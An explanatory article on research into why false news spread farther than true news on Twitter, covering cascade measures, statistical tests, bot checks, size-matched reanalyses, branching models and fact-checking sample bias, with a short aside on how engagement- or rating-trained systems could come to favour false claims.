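# Novelty, emotion and the engagement advantage of false news

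## What do "false news", "spread" and "engagement" mean?

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false news on Twitter travelled farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. They suggested that novelty and emotional reactions were the reason.

Twitter, now called X, is a social network on which people post short messages and pass on ("retweet") the messages of others. The claim is about human behaviour on that one network, but it matters to anyone who trains a computer system on human reactions. A feed that learns from clicks and reshares will show more of whatever gets them. If false claims get more of them, the feed will come to favour false claims, even though nobody intended it to. A chatbot tuned on its users' ratings might do the same, if people rate answers in the way they share news. That condition is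 easy to overlook because everyday words like "spread", "reach" and "popular" combine several different things.

### Claims, rumours and cascades

Vosoughi and colleagues define news as any claim posted on Twitter, whoever the source, so a newspaper article and a stranger's captioned photograph both qualify. False news is a claim that fact-checkers have found false. The researchers took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and converted them to a five-point scale. They then grouped "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true", and labelled the middle of the scale "mixed". A story they class as false may therefore contain some truth.

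The definition of false news does not depend on intent, so someone who shares a wrong health tip to help a friend is spreading false news. Vosoughi and colleagues avoided the phrase "fake news" partly because it implies deliberate distortion, and partly because politicians had come to use it for any outlet that did not support them.

The outlet's reputation doesn't affect how a story is classified either. Some colleagues had urged the three researchers to sort stories by "reliable sources". They refused, arguing that conservative and liberal Americans trust opposite sets of outlets. In their own sample, they also found no correlation between how far the public trusted a source and how many of its checked stories were true. Other researchers do rate whole websites, which is much quicker but doesn't establish whether a particular story is true, since a respected paper can print a falsehood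 and a disreputable site can print the correct football scores. Checking story by story limits "true news" to claims that a fact-checker thought worth investigating and then confirmed, which excludes most ordinary reporting.

A rumour is a claim as it passes from person to person. In everyday English the word implies that the claim is doubtful, but here a rumour can be true. A cascade is one original post together with the unbroken chain of reshares that starts from it. If ten people independently post the same claim and nobody reshares it, there is one rumour with ten cascades of one user each. If two people post it and each draws 100 reshares, there is one rumour with two cascades of 101 users each.

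### The shape of a cascade

The size of a cascade is the number of users in it, including the one who started it. Its depth is the number of reshare steps from the original post to the most distant user. Its breadth at a given depth is the number of users that many steps from the original post, and its maximum breadth is the largest of these numbers. "Farther" in the 2018 claim refers to size, "deeper" to depth and "more broadly" to maximum breadth. "Faster" refers to how many minutes a cascade took to reach a given size or depth.

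A further measure, structural virality, comes from Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. They wanted a number that separates two ways of becoming popular. In a broadcast, one account with a large audience posts something and thousands reshare it directly. In viral spread, each person passes the thing to a few others, who pass it to a few more. Depth is a poor guide to the difference, since a huge broadcast with one long thin branch hanging off it counts as deep. The average depth of all users is better but also fails: a post may creep along a chain of obscure accounts until a celebrity picks it up, and then nearly everyone in the cascade is far from the start although a single person did almost all the work. Goel and colleagues therefore took the average distance between every pair of users, wherever they sit. For a cascade of n users, with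 d(i, j) the number of steps between users i and j:

structural virality = (sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Five users make ten pairs. In a star, one user posts and the other four reshare directly from the poster. The four pairs that include the poster are one step apart, and the six pairs of resharers are two steps apart, so the average distance is (4 + 12) ÷ 10 = 1.6. In a chain, each user reshares from the one before. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, so the average distance is 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0.

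| Five users arranged as | Size | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: one post, four direct reshares | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Fork: two direct reshares, one of which draws two more | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Chain, started at one end | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Chain, started in the middle | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The fork and the last chain have the same size, depth and breadth, and only structural virality separates them. The two chains differ a good deal in depth but have the same structural virality, because the formula does not include who posted first. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) makes this criticism using five-user cascades like these. Nine such cascades are possible, but their structural virality can only be 1.6, 1.8 or 2.0. The paper's alternative measure counts only the paths from each user down to later resharers, and it gives each of the nine a different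 value. Who posted first can matter for news, because a claim posted by a celebrity and one posted by an unknown user and then reshared by a celebrity may form the same star.

Structural virality also depends on the size of the cascade. A star of n users has a structural virality of 2 − 2/n, which stays below 2 however large the broadcast, while a chain of n users has (n + 1) ÷ 3. At five users these two extremes are 1.6 and 2.0, and at a thousand users they are about 2 and about 334. A value near 2 could therefore describe a tiny chain or an enormous broadcast, so comparing the structural virality of two sets of cascades means little without knowing how large the cascades in each set were.

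All of these measures except size also rest on a reconstruction. Twitter's records credit every reshare to the original post, which would make every cascade a star, so Vosoughi and colleagues rebuilt the paths from records of who followed whom. Suppose Ann posts, Ben reshares, and Cat reshares later. If Cat follows Ben but not Ann, the method assigns her reshare to Ben, and the cascade has depth 2. If she follows Ann, the method assigns it to Ann, even though Cat may have reshared because she saw Ben's reshare. Depth in this literature is therefore a sensible inference about who got the claim from whom.

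### Comparing two sets of cascades

Averages are of little use here because most posts barely spread. In Goel and colleagues' data, over 99% of cascades ended within a single generation, and only about one in a thousand was even moderately popular. Researchers therefore plot the complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), a curve whose height at each value on the horizontal axis is the share of cascades that exceed that value.

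In an invented example, ten cascades of true claims have sizes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, and ten cascades of false claims have sizes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 100. Two of the ten true cascades have more than one user, so the true curve is at 20% at size 1, while the false curve is at 50%. At size 5 the true curve has dropped to zero, but the false curve is still at 20% and doesn't reach zero until size 100. The group with the higher curve has a larger share of large cascades. A reader can see how big the top 1% of cascades are by finding where the curve crosses 1% and reading the size below that point on the horizontal axis. Because large cascades are so rare, authors usually draw the axes on logarithmic scales, where the step from 1% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the step from 100% to 10%. This makes the far right of the plot look as reliable as the left, even though it may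 be based on only a handful of cascades.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) statistic is the largest vertical gap between two such curves, measured on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the gap is widest just above size 1, where the curves are at 50% and 20%, so the statistic is 0.3. A value of 0 means the two distributions are the same, and a value of 1 means they do not overlap.

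The p-value that goes with it is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both groups really came from one distribution. It depends heavily on the amount of data. With ten cascades on each side, the usual large-sample formula gives p below 0.05 only when the gap is about 0.6 or more, so a gap of 0.3 is not significant. With a million observations on each side, a gap of 0.003 is enough to push p below 0.001. *Too Big to Fail*, a 2013 commentary on research in information systems, calls this the p-value problem: in very large samples p-values go quickly to zero, and a researcher who relies on them alone can end up claiming support for results of no practical importance. In the Twitter paper, Vosoughi and colleagues compared how often the spreaders of true and of false claims had accounts verified by Twitter, and found a K–S statistic of 0.004, with p below 0.001. For a yes-or-no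 trait the statistic is the difference between two percentages, so this statistically significant gap was only 0.4 of a percentage point.

The size of the K–S statistic therefore deserves more attention than its p-value, though the size can mislead too. If 0.5% of false cascades and 0.05% of true ones passed a thousand users, that would be a tenfold difference in the cascades people worry about, yet the gap between the curves at that point would be only 0.0045. The statistic can be small even when the tails differ greatly, so one needs the curves as well. The textbook p-value is also calculated as if every cascade were a separate piece of evidence. A thousand cascades of one rumour share a topic, a moment and often a photograph, so they are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Vosoughi and colleagues allowed for this by grouping cascades by rumour when calculating their standard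 errors.

### Seeing, engaging, believing, approving

A woman sees a social media post about a bridge closing near her home. She doubts the claim, thinks the post is poor, and replies to ask where the news comes from. She was exposed to the claim and engaged with it, but she neither believed it nor approved of it. Her neighbour reads the same post, believes it and takes another road to work, but doesn't like, reply to or share it. The platform's records would show the woman's reply but perhaps nothing from her neighbour.

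Exposure means that a claim appeared in front of someone. Research on cascades mostly cannot measure it. When Vosoughi and colleagues write that a claim "reached" a number of people, they count only those who posted or reshared it, not those who read it without sharing. If one claim gets fifty reshares from a thousand viewers and another gets fifty from a hundred thousand, their cascades are the same size, even though viewers were far more likely to share the first.

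Engagement is recorded behaviour towards content, such as clicking, liking, replying, resharing or spending time on it. It can be hostile. In the Twitter study, the researchers found the rumours through replies that linked to a fact-checking site, and someone who answers a false post with a link debunking it is engaging with false news in order to contradict it. The researchers left replies out of the cascades because they could not tell whether the people replying agreed with the post. They kept plain retweets, reasoning that these generally "represent people agreeing with what is being shared". That is probably right for most retweets, but it is an assumption. Nobody asked the users, and people do share things because they are funny or alarming, without having decided whether they are true.

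Researchers can't observe belief directly, so they have to ask readers about it. People can also come to believe a claim without engaging with it. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) cite earlier work in which repeated exposure to false information led many users to think it true. A false claim can therefore do damage among people who never liked, shared or answered it.

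Approval is an explicit judgment of quality, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer or a choice between two answers. Unlike engagement, it is a deliberate evaluation. But people can still approve of a false answer because they believe it, because it is well written, or because it is what they hoped to hear.

### How judgements become behaviour

Developers use people's preferences to train AI systems through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. In the common version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even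 split, and a one-point lead predicts that about 73% of people would choose A. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This changes the language model's answers to everyone, including on subjects no rater ever saw. Because the scores predict raters' choices, truth affects them only as far as the raters noticed it and cared about it. A developer could also train the model on engagement by replacing the raters' choices with clicks or minutes of use.

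## How much farther and faster did false news travel on Twitter?

Most claims on Twitter, true or false, spread little or not at all. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims were more likely than true ones to get a first reshare, and that almost none of the very large cascades were true. By the counts in the study's supplement, false cascades averaged about 43 users and true ones about 8. A few huge cascades raise both averages, so the averages depend a good deal on how the researchers collected their sample.

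### From fact-checks to cascades

The three researchers copied the title, text and verdict of each investigation from the archives of the six fact-checking sites. Sites that investigated the same rumour agreed on the verdict 95 to 98% of the time. They disagreed only about whether a rumour was "mixed" or mostly true or mostly false, and no site rated a rumour false that another rated true.

Next they searched Twitter's full historical archive for English-language tweets that linked to any of the six sites. (Twitter gave them access and funding.) They found about 500,000 and kept only the direct replies to other tweets, because people who reply with a link to Snopes usually mean that Snopes has looked into the claim. Each tweet that drew such a reply became a rumour in the sample, labelled with the linked article's verdict.

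Some people link to a fact-check unrelated to the tweet they are answering. To catch these, the researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and compared each tweet with the headline of the linked article. They discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.5, checked pairs between 0.5 and 0.9 by hand, and accepted the rest. This removed 10,331 cascades. They also dropped any original tweet that linked to a fact-checking site, because they wanted to study claims that were still unverified when people shared them.

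A photograph with a false caption can circulate in hundreds of copies, and perhaps only one of them gets a reply with a fact-check. The researchers then looked for the other copies with Google's reverse image search and used software to read any text inside the images. They collected every English-language original tweet that contained the same picture, link or text, whether or not anyone had replied to it with a fact-check, and then gathered all the retweets. They kept tweets that users had since deleted, which matters because people may well delete a post after learning that it is false.

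The dataset contained 2,448 rumours, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed. Users posted these rumours independently 126,301 times, producing 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 mixed ones. The paper's abstract calls these cascades "~126,000 stories", which has misled many readers. There were only 2,448 distinct stories, and the comparison between truth and falsehood rests on the 490 true and 1,699 false ones.

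People posted false and true rumours afresh about equally often, with an average of about 49 cascades for each false rumour and 50 for each true one. The rumours differed in what other users did with the tweets once they were posted. About 94% of the people who started a cascade started only one, but a few accounts started many. One account started 4,717 of the false cascades, or 6% of them, and the busiest source of true ones started 928.

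### How large the gap was

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 1,699 | 490 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades with at least one reshare | 31,858 (39%) | 6,149 (25%) |
| Average users per cascade | 43 | 8 |
| Users in the largest cascade | 46,895 | 1,649 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 |
| Average lifetime | 150 hours | 72 hours |

The lifetimes (the time from the original tweet to the last retweet) come from Pröllochs and colleagues, who studied the same cascades. The other rows come from the 2018 supplement, though some required dividing one figure by another.

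The third row explains why Vosoughi and colleagues reported the same K–S statistic, 0.134, for size, depth and maximum breadth. The curves for true and false cascades are farthest apart at the first reshare. 39% of false cascades got at least one reshare, compared with 25% of true ones, and a cascade without any has the smallest possible size, depth and breadth. So all three statistics reflect the same fact, that a false claim was 13.4 percentage points more likely to be reshared at all.

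Standard errors grouped by rumour give a stricter test of these differences than the p-values attached to the statistics, which are practically zero. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary from sample to sample. The gap in average size, measured on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.4 standard errors, and the gaps in depth and breadth are similar. These gaps exceed the usual threshold of two, but not by as much as the near-zero p-values imply. The gap in average structural virality is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is below the threshold.

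The best-known figures describe extreme cascades. The top 1% of false cascades, about 800 of them, routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, whereas true claims rarely reached more than 1,000. The largest false cascade had fewer than 47,000 users, so the upper figure is generous. The paper also states that the truth never travelled beyond a depth of 10, but its supplement lists a true cascade with a depth of 12, so "almost never" would be safer. The top 0.01% of false cascades, only about eight of 82,605, went deeper than 19 steps.

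True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. These averages include only the cascades that got that far, and hardly any true ones did. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so the sixfold figure is based only on true cascades that ended between 1,500 and 1,649 users. According to the supplement's tables, there were at least two. The figure is therefore not a constant that applies to false news in general. It is safer to conclude that false claims reached large audiences, sometimes quickly, and that true claims rarely did.

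Whether a claim was reshared depended more on its subject than on its truth. Among political cascades, 63% of the false ones and 37% of the true ones got at least one reshare, compared with 26% and 18% for all other subjects combined. The mix of subjects cannot explain the overall result, because false claims were more likely to be reshared in both groups, and politics made up slightly more of the true cascades (39%) than of the false ones (33%).

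### Popular accounts and bots

Vosoughi and colleagues found that users who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer people, posted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true news. The differences were modest but not trivial, with K–S statistics from 0.054 for activity to 0.136 for the number of accounts followed. The researchers inferred that false news spread despite these disadvantages. That inference goes a little far because the comparison pools everybody who took part. Large cascades draw in many ordinary users with small followings, and the false cascades were larger, so some of the difference in followers may be a result of the spread.

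A stronger test looks at who posted the claim in the first place. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no event. The event here was a retweet. Each of the 3.7 million observations was an instance in the data in which, as they put it, there "could have been a retweet". If p is the probability of a retweet, the model has this form:

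ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + 0.535 × (1 if the rumour is false, otherwise 0) + terms for the account

The account terms cover the original poster's followers, accounts followed, activity, account age and verified status. The odds of a retweet are p ÷ (1 − p), and the model adds 0.535 to the logarithm of the odds when a rumour is false. This multiplies the odds by e^0.535 = 1.71, which is the basis for the paper's statement that falsehoods were "70% more likely to be retweeted".

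Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an event is rare. If 1% of viewers would reshare a true claim, the odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1.71 gives a probability of 1.7%, which is 70% more. Odds and probabilities differ more when an event is common. If the starting probability is 30%, the same multiplication gives 42%, which is only about 40% more. Few people who see a tweet retweet it, so "70% more likely" is a fair paraphrase for Twitter, but it would be wrong for a setting where sharing is common.

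Having a verified poster had a larger effect in the model than falsehood did, multiplying the odds by 4.2. The comparison group included both true and mixed rumours, so the estimate for falsehood does not compare false claims with strictly true ones. The model also did not control for a tweet's subject, its wording or whether it contained a photograph, all of which could differ between false and true claims. The gap remains among posters with similar accounts, but the model does not show what people were responding to in the false claims. Vosoughi and colleagues thought it was their novelty, and looked for signs of this in the emotions expressed in replies.

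Another possibility was that automated accounts, or bots, did the spreading. The researchers ran every account through BotOrNot, a program that uses more than a thousand features of an account, such as the timing of its posts, to score how automated it looks from 0 to 1. They removed the 13.2% of accounts that scored 0.5 or more, its developers' recommended threshold, and all the results so far come from the remaining accounts. They then repeated the analysis under other rules for handling bots. The counts in the supplement show how often a cascade got at least one reshare under each rule.

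| Accounts removed before the analysis | False cascades with a reshare | True cascades with a reshare | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 31.9% | 16.2 |
| Score of 0.5 or more (main analysis) | 38.6% | 25.2% | 13.4 |
| The same, and every cascade that a bot started | 31.9% | 20.8% | 11.1 |
| Score of 0.4 or more (27% of accounts) | 26.0% | 20.6% | 5.5 |
| Score of 0.3 or more (54% of accounts) | 25.5% | 19.3% | 6.3 |
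| Those that a different detection program flagged (11%) | 37.4% | 21.1% | 16.3 |

Adding the bots back increased the size of true and false cascades by similar proportions. Bots were somewhat more common among the accounts that spread false claims (14%) than among those that spread true ones (10%), but removing the bots did not eliminate the advantage of false news. The researchers concluded that people, not bots, were responsible for that advantage.

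That conclusion holds at the recommended threshold. The fourth and fifth rows support it less strongly, because the gap falls to less than half its original size. The researchers wrote that all their findings still held in these tests, which is true of the direction. For the strictest test, they also reported a K–S statistic of 0.023 for depth, which does not fit their own counts, since those imply a gap of at least 0.063. Removing 54% of all accounts must remove many real people, so these rows do not show that bots caused the effect. They do suggest that accounts that look somewhat automated did a disproportionate share of the early resharing of false claims. The sizes of the largest cascades changed much less. Even in the strictest test, the largest false cascade had about 35,000 users and the largest true one about 1,000.

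### Comparing cascades of the same size

The 2018 paper presents "farther", "deeper" and "more broadly" as separate findings, but if false cascades are larger, they will usually be deeper and broader too. A cascade of three users, for example, cannot have a depth of 10 or a breadth of 500. Testing whether false news also spreads in a different way requires comparing cascades of equal size.

*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) used the same Twitter data to compare true and false cascades of the same size. In an invented example, cascades of 10 users have an average depth of 2 and cascades of 100 users have an average depth of 5, whether the claim is true or false. If 90 of 100 true cascades are small and 10 are large, their average depth is 2.3. If 50 of 100 false cascades are small and 50 are large, their average depth is 3.5.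 Pairing each true cascade with a false one of the same size gives a false group that also has 90 small cascades and 10 large ones, so its average depth drops to 2.3, the same as that of the true group.

Once Juul and Ugander controlled for cascade size in the real Twitter data, the differences between true and false news in depth, maximum breadth and structural virality almost entirely disappeared. *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (Stanford News, 2021), the university's report on the research, gives the example of a true story and a false story that each reached 100 people and could not be told apart by their diffusion patterns.

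Structural differences remained when Juul and Ugander applied the same size-matching method to the Twitter cascades of videos, pictures, news stories and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected. Petitions and videos still spread in different ways when their cascades were equally large, whereas true and false rumours with cascades of equal size had shown little or no difference.

The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so the false cascades above that size, which people worry about most, have no true counterpart. A matched comparison therefore cannot show whether a true story that reached 40,000 people would have spread in the same way as the false ones did.

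### How a higher infectiousness produces larger and deeper cascades

Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in infectiousness, the average number of reshares each share produces. A simple model called a branching process shows how a difference in infectiousness alone could produce all the other differences.

If 50 people see each share of a story and 1% of them reshare it, each share leads to half a reshare on average, so the story's infectiousness, R, is 0.5. If 1.7% reshare it, R is 0.85. The ratio between the two values comes from the 70% in the regression, but the values themselves are illustrative, not measurements from Twitter.

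One original post leads to R reshares on average. Each of these leads to R more, which makes R × R users at the second step, and so on. The expected number of users k steps from the original post is therefore R^k. Adding up all the steps gives the expected size of the cascade:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), as long as R is below 1

For R = 0.5 this is 2 users, and for R = 0.85 it is 6.7. The table shows what a thousand original posts would lead to in each case.

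| Expected users per 1,000 original posts | R = 0.5 | R = 0.85 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step away | 500 | 850 | 1.7 |
| 2 steps away | 250 | 723 | 2.9 |
| 5 steps away | 31 | 444 | 14 |
| 10 steps away | 1 | 197 | about 200 |
| All users, with the original posters | 2,000 | 6,667 | 3.3 |

In the model, false news has the same 1.7-fold advantage at every step because people are a bit more likely to pass it on. That advantage compounds to a factor of about 200 over ten steps, so the tenth step has many false cascades and only a handful of true ones, even though false news has no special ability to travel down long chains.

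The model also accounts for the result of the matching. Assume that the number of reshares following each share has a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare and independent events. The probability that a share leads to exactly c reshares is then e^(−R) × R^c ÷ c!. To get the probability of a whole cascade of n users, multiply these terms together, one for each user. Everyone except the original poster is somebody's reshare, so the values of c add up to n − 1, and the product is:

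e^(−Rn) × R^(n−1) ÷ (c₁! × c₂! × … × cₙ!)

In this expression, R appears only together with n, and the shape of the cascade affects only the factorials, which don't contain R. Among cascades of equal size, changing R therefore multiplies the probability of every shape by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. With three users, for instance, a chain is twice as likely as a star whether R is 0.5 or 0.85, so two thirds of three-user cascades are chains. If true and false rumours differed only in R, their cascades would be indistinguishable after matching on size.

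In some models, cascades of the same size can still differ in shape. If false claims passed from friend to friend while true ones went out from a few accounts with huge followings, cascades of 100 users would have different shapes, and matching them by size would reveal this. Juul and Ugander worked out when structural differences reduce to differences in size for several standard models. Their result for real rumours is what one would expect if R were the only difference, but it doesn't prove this, since other mechanisms might also produce similar shapes.

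R can be calculated from the counts without assuming a model. The false cascades contained 3,525,344 users, counting a person once for each cascade they joined. Of these, 82,605 were original posters and the rest were resharers, so each share led on average to 3,442,739 ÷ 3,525,344 = 0.977 reshares. The same calculation for true cascades, with 202,348 users, gives 0.879. These values differ by only 11%, but the average false cascade is five times as large as the average true one, because average size equals 1 ÷ (1 − R), which rises steeply as R approaches 1. The 11% gap is smaller than the regression's 70%, perhaps partly because R depends on how many people see a share as well as on how likely each of them is to pass it on, and the people who spread false claims had fewer followers.

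The real data are also much more uneven than the model predicts. With a Poisson distribution and an R of 0.977, about 62% of false cascades would get at least one reshare, but only 39% did. Most posts on Twitter get no reshares, while a few, often from accounts with very large audiences, get thousands. Although the branching process is a poor description of who retweets whom, it explains well why a small advantage can grow into a large one.

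### What the reanalysis changed

The reanalysis takes the difference in size between false and true cascades from the 2018 data and uses it to explain the other differences, though some accounts make it sound like a refutation of the 2018 result. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* introduces the findings as going against the conventional wisdom that fake news spreads faster and wider than the truth, but goes on to explain that false cascades were bigger, and that bigger cascades are usually broader and deeper as well. Juul told Stanford News that the patterns follow from the fact that "fake news spreads person to person at a higher rate".

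The matched comparison does undermine a claim about how false news spread. Vosoughi and colleagues had written that falsehood spread virally from person to person and not simply through broadcasts, as though this set it apart from the truth. But true stories of the same size spread in much the same way. It is still the case that false claims got a first reshare more often, reached larger audiences and went deeper, although their larger size explains the greater depth.

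Speed is harder to settle. R determines how many reshares a share leads to, but not how soon they come. A higher R still makes a cascade reach 1,500 users earlier, because each step adds more people, so infectiousness explains some of the gap in speed. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), Pröllochs and Feuerriegel analysed the individual reshares in the same data, and in one version they held the final size of the cascade constant. They found that false rumours were reshared more quickly than true ones at greater depth, but more slowly as the rumour got older.

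Pröllochs and Feuerriegel also found that false rumours still drew more reshares per retweet than true ones at equal cascade size, and that this advantage grew with depth and shrank with age. A finished cascade of n users always contains n − 1 reshares, so at a fixed size the finding can only be about where in the cascade the reshares happened and when. It points to some structural difference between true and false rumours, which is compatible with size explaining the differences "almost entirely". They presented their result as a difference in the unit of analysis, since Juul and Ugander had compared whole cascades.

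Size also deserves more weight than shape because depth, breadth and structural virality all depend on reconstructed paths, and the 2018 study assumed that people never reshare a tweet from somebody they do not follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 40,839 of the 2018 cascades by a different method in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, which had not been peer reviewed. For each reshare, they drew the likely source at random from everyone who had shared the tweet earlier, giving more weight to accounts with many followers and to accounts that had shared it recently. They tried nine weightings and built a hundred versions of every cascade under each.

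For cascades of about 100 users or more, the overlap between the links in the rebuilt version and those in the 2018 version was consistently below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. DeVerna and colleagues also compared the distributions of depth, breadth and structural virality from all ten reconstructions, and 122 of the 135 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The more weight they gave to recent sharers, the deeper, narrower and more structurally viral the cascades became. They do not claim that their method is more accurate, since nobody outside the company has records of the true paths. They also did not test whether the gap between true and false news would grow or shrink, so their paper is not evidence against that gap. But their results show that figures such as a depth of 19 or a maximum breadth of 29,527 depend partly on the method used to reconstruct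 the cascades.

The part of the 2018 finding that remains after the matching is the difference in cascade size, which can be measured without reconstructing reshare paths. So can the average number of reshares per share, which can be calculated from the number of users and the number of cascades.

Platforms could slow false news by targeting the route it takes only if that route were distinctive. Ugander told Stanford News that showing fewer posts from accounts with large followings, or putting warnings on posts that had come through a long chain of reshares, would slow true and false news equally. A program that tried to recognise false claims by the shape of their cascades would also struggle, because it would mostly be learning to detect size. He and Juul favour lowering the rate at which people pass on false claims, for instance by getting them to consider whether a story is accurate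 before they share it. In the branching model, a small reduction in that rate would have a large effect, because lowering R from 0.85 to 0.75 cuts the expected size of a cascade from 6.7 users to 4.

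## Does the advantage hold for other stories and other platforms?

Vosoughi and colleagues and the researchers who reanalysed their data all used the same 2,448 Twitter rumours, which six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Comparisons based on other samples have had mixed results. Accurate posts got more shares than false or misleading ones on Facebook in 2013, and among posts that Twitter users checked from 2021 onwards. On seven platforms in 2024, links to unreliable news sites got slightly more likes and reshares than links to reliable ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose the true posts.

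### How a claim gets into a fact-checked sample

Fact-checkers choose claims that people doubt, ask about or share widely. Many false claims meet that condition, but a true claim meets it only if it sounds false to somebody. People might ask Snopes whether a man survived a fall from the 40th floor, but they are unlikely to ask whether the council approved its budget. The true claims in a fact-checked sample are therefore the strange or contested ones, so a study that uses the sample compares false claims with true claims that people suspected were false.

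Which claims fact-checkers investigate can change the result a great deal. Suppose people post 1,000 false claims and 10,000 true ones in a month. The false claims average 20 reshares each. Of the true claims, 9,900 are ordinary and average 2 reshares. The other 100 are so surprising that people doubt them, and they are the only true claims fact-checkers investigate.

| Average reshares of the surprising true claims | False against true, among checked claims | False against true, among all claims |
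|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 against 10 | 20 against 2.1 |
| 30 | 20 against 30 | 20 against 2.3 |

In the first row, false claims do better in the fact-checked sample, but the sample understates their lead. In the second row, true claims do better in the sample, although among all claims, false ones get almost nine times as many reshares as true ones.

The way fact-checkers choose claims can also exaggerate the lead of false ones. Fact-checkers have limited time, so they may check a false claim because it is already spreading and miss one that stops after two reshares. They may check a true claim for another reason, such as a politician saying it in a debate. The false claims in the sample would then be more widely shared than false claims usually are, without the same bias among the true claims.

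Vosoughi and colleagues knew about this problem, and wrote that they could think of no more objective way to separate true from false content than to rely on several independent organisations. Their sample suits their stated interest in unverified and contested claims, but is much less suited to studying true news in general.

### Rumours that no fact-checker had investigated

To test whether the six organisations' choice of rumours had produced their result, Vosoughi and colleagues built a second sample from rumours that none of the six had investigated. They found these by running a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016. They then trained three undergraduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Wellesley College to check the rumours. The students worked independently, using simple web searches, and labelled each rumour true, false or mixed.

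The three students investigated 13,240 cascades and all agreed on the verdict for 90% of them. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the cascades with a unanimous verdict, the false ones again tended to be larger, deeper and broader. The K–S statistic was 0.131 for size and 0.139 for both depth and maximum breadth, compared with 0.134 for all three measures in the main sample. The results were the same when the researchers accepted a verdict from two of the three students.

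This is good evidence that the 2018 result does not depend on which stories Snopes or PolitiFact choose to check. It is weaker evidence about news in general, because the students did not pick tweets at random either. *A Semi-automatic Method for Efficient Detection of Stories on Social Media* (Vosoughi and Roy, 2016) describes the detection program, which uses language processing and clustering to find assertions about real-world events, such as eyewitness accounts, police statements, press reports or false rumours. Because the program groups similar tweets, it will tend to find stories that a fair number of people are already tweeting about.

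Vosoughi and colleagues conceded that even the second sample might favour stories that had spread widely. They argued that both samples would then consist of stories with a "visible footprint on Twitter", and that these are the ones that matter. That is reasonable if the question is which popular rumours become most popular. But it doesn't show how a typical false claim compares with a typical true one, because nobody knows how many false claims left no footprint.

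The students' method may also have favoured false claims that spread widely. To call a claim false, a student needed to find something online that contradicted it. A false claim that reaches thousands of people often provokes a rebuttal, but one that reaches ten people usually does not, so the student might have had to leave it undecided. This problem affects true claims less, because newspapers report a real event whether or not a particular tweet about it spreads. It is hard to say how much this affected the labels. The second sample also came from the same platform as the first, in the same language, and from a single year that included an American presidential election.

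### Photographs on Facebook

*Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), published four years before the Twitter paper, compared true and false rumours on Facebook and found that the true ones got more shares. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook and could use its internal records. They collected 249,035 comments that linked to a Snopes article, posted in July and August 2013 on photos or reshares of photos. From these they identified 16,672 cascades of public photos, with 62.5 million shares in total, and they used Snopes's verdict on each rumour.

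False rumours got fewer shares per upload than true ones, averaging 108 against 163, but more shares in total because people uploaded them far more often. False rumours made up 62% of uploads and true ones 9%, although 45% of the rumours in Snopes's archive were false and 26% were true. For every 100 uploads, that works out at about 6,700 shares for false rumours (62 × 108) and 1,500 for true ones (9 × 163).

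Friggeri and colleagues called their sample "heavily biased". It includes a cascade only if somebody posted a link to Snopes somewhere in it, and large cascades offer many more chances for that. If p is the probability that any one photo or share draws such a comment, the probability of finding a cascade with n photos and shares is roughly:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The researchers estimated p from cascades with more than 10,000 shares, because their method would miss almost none of those. The estimates were 0.346% for false rumours and 0.303% for true ones, which give the following chances of finding a cascade.

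| Photos and shares in the cascade | Chance of finding it, if false | Chance of finding it, if true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 29% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 95% |

A cascade of 1,000 shares was nearly 30 times as likely to enter the sample as a cascade of 10. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate how many small cascades they had missed. The cascades they found average about 3,700 shares, so the much lower figures of 163 and 108 presumably include this correction.

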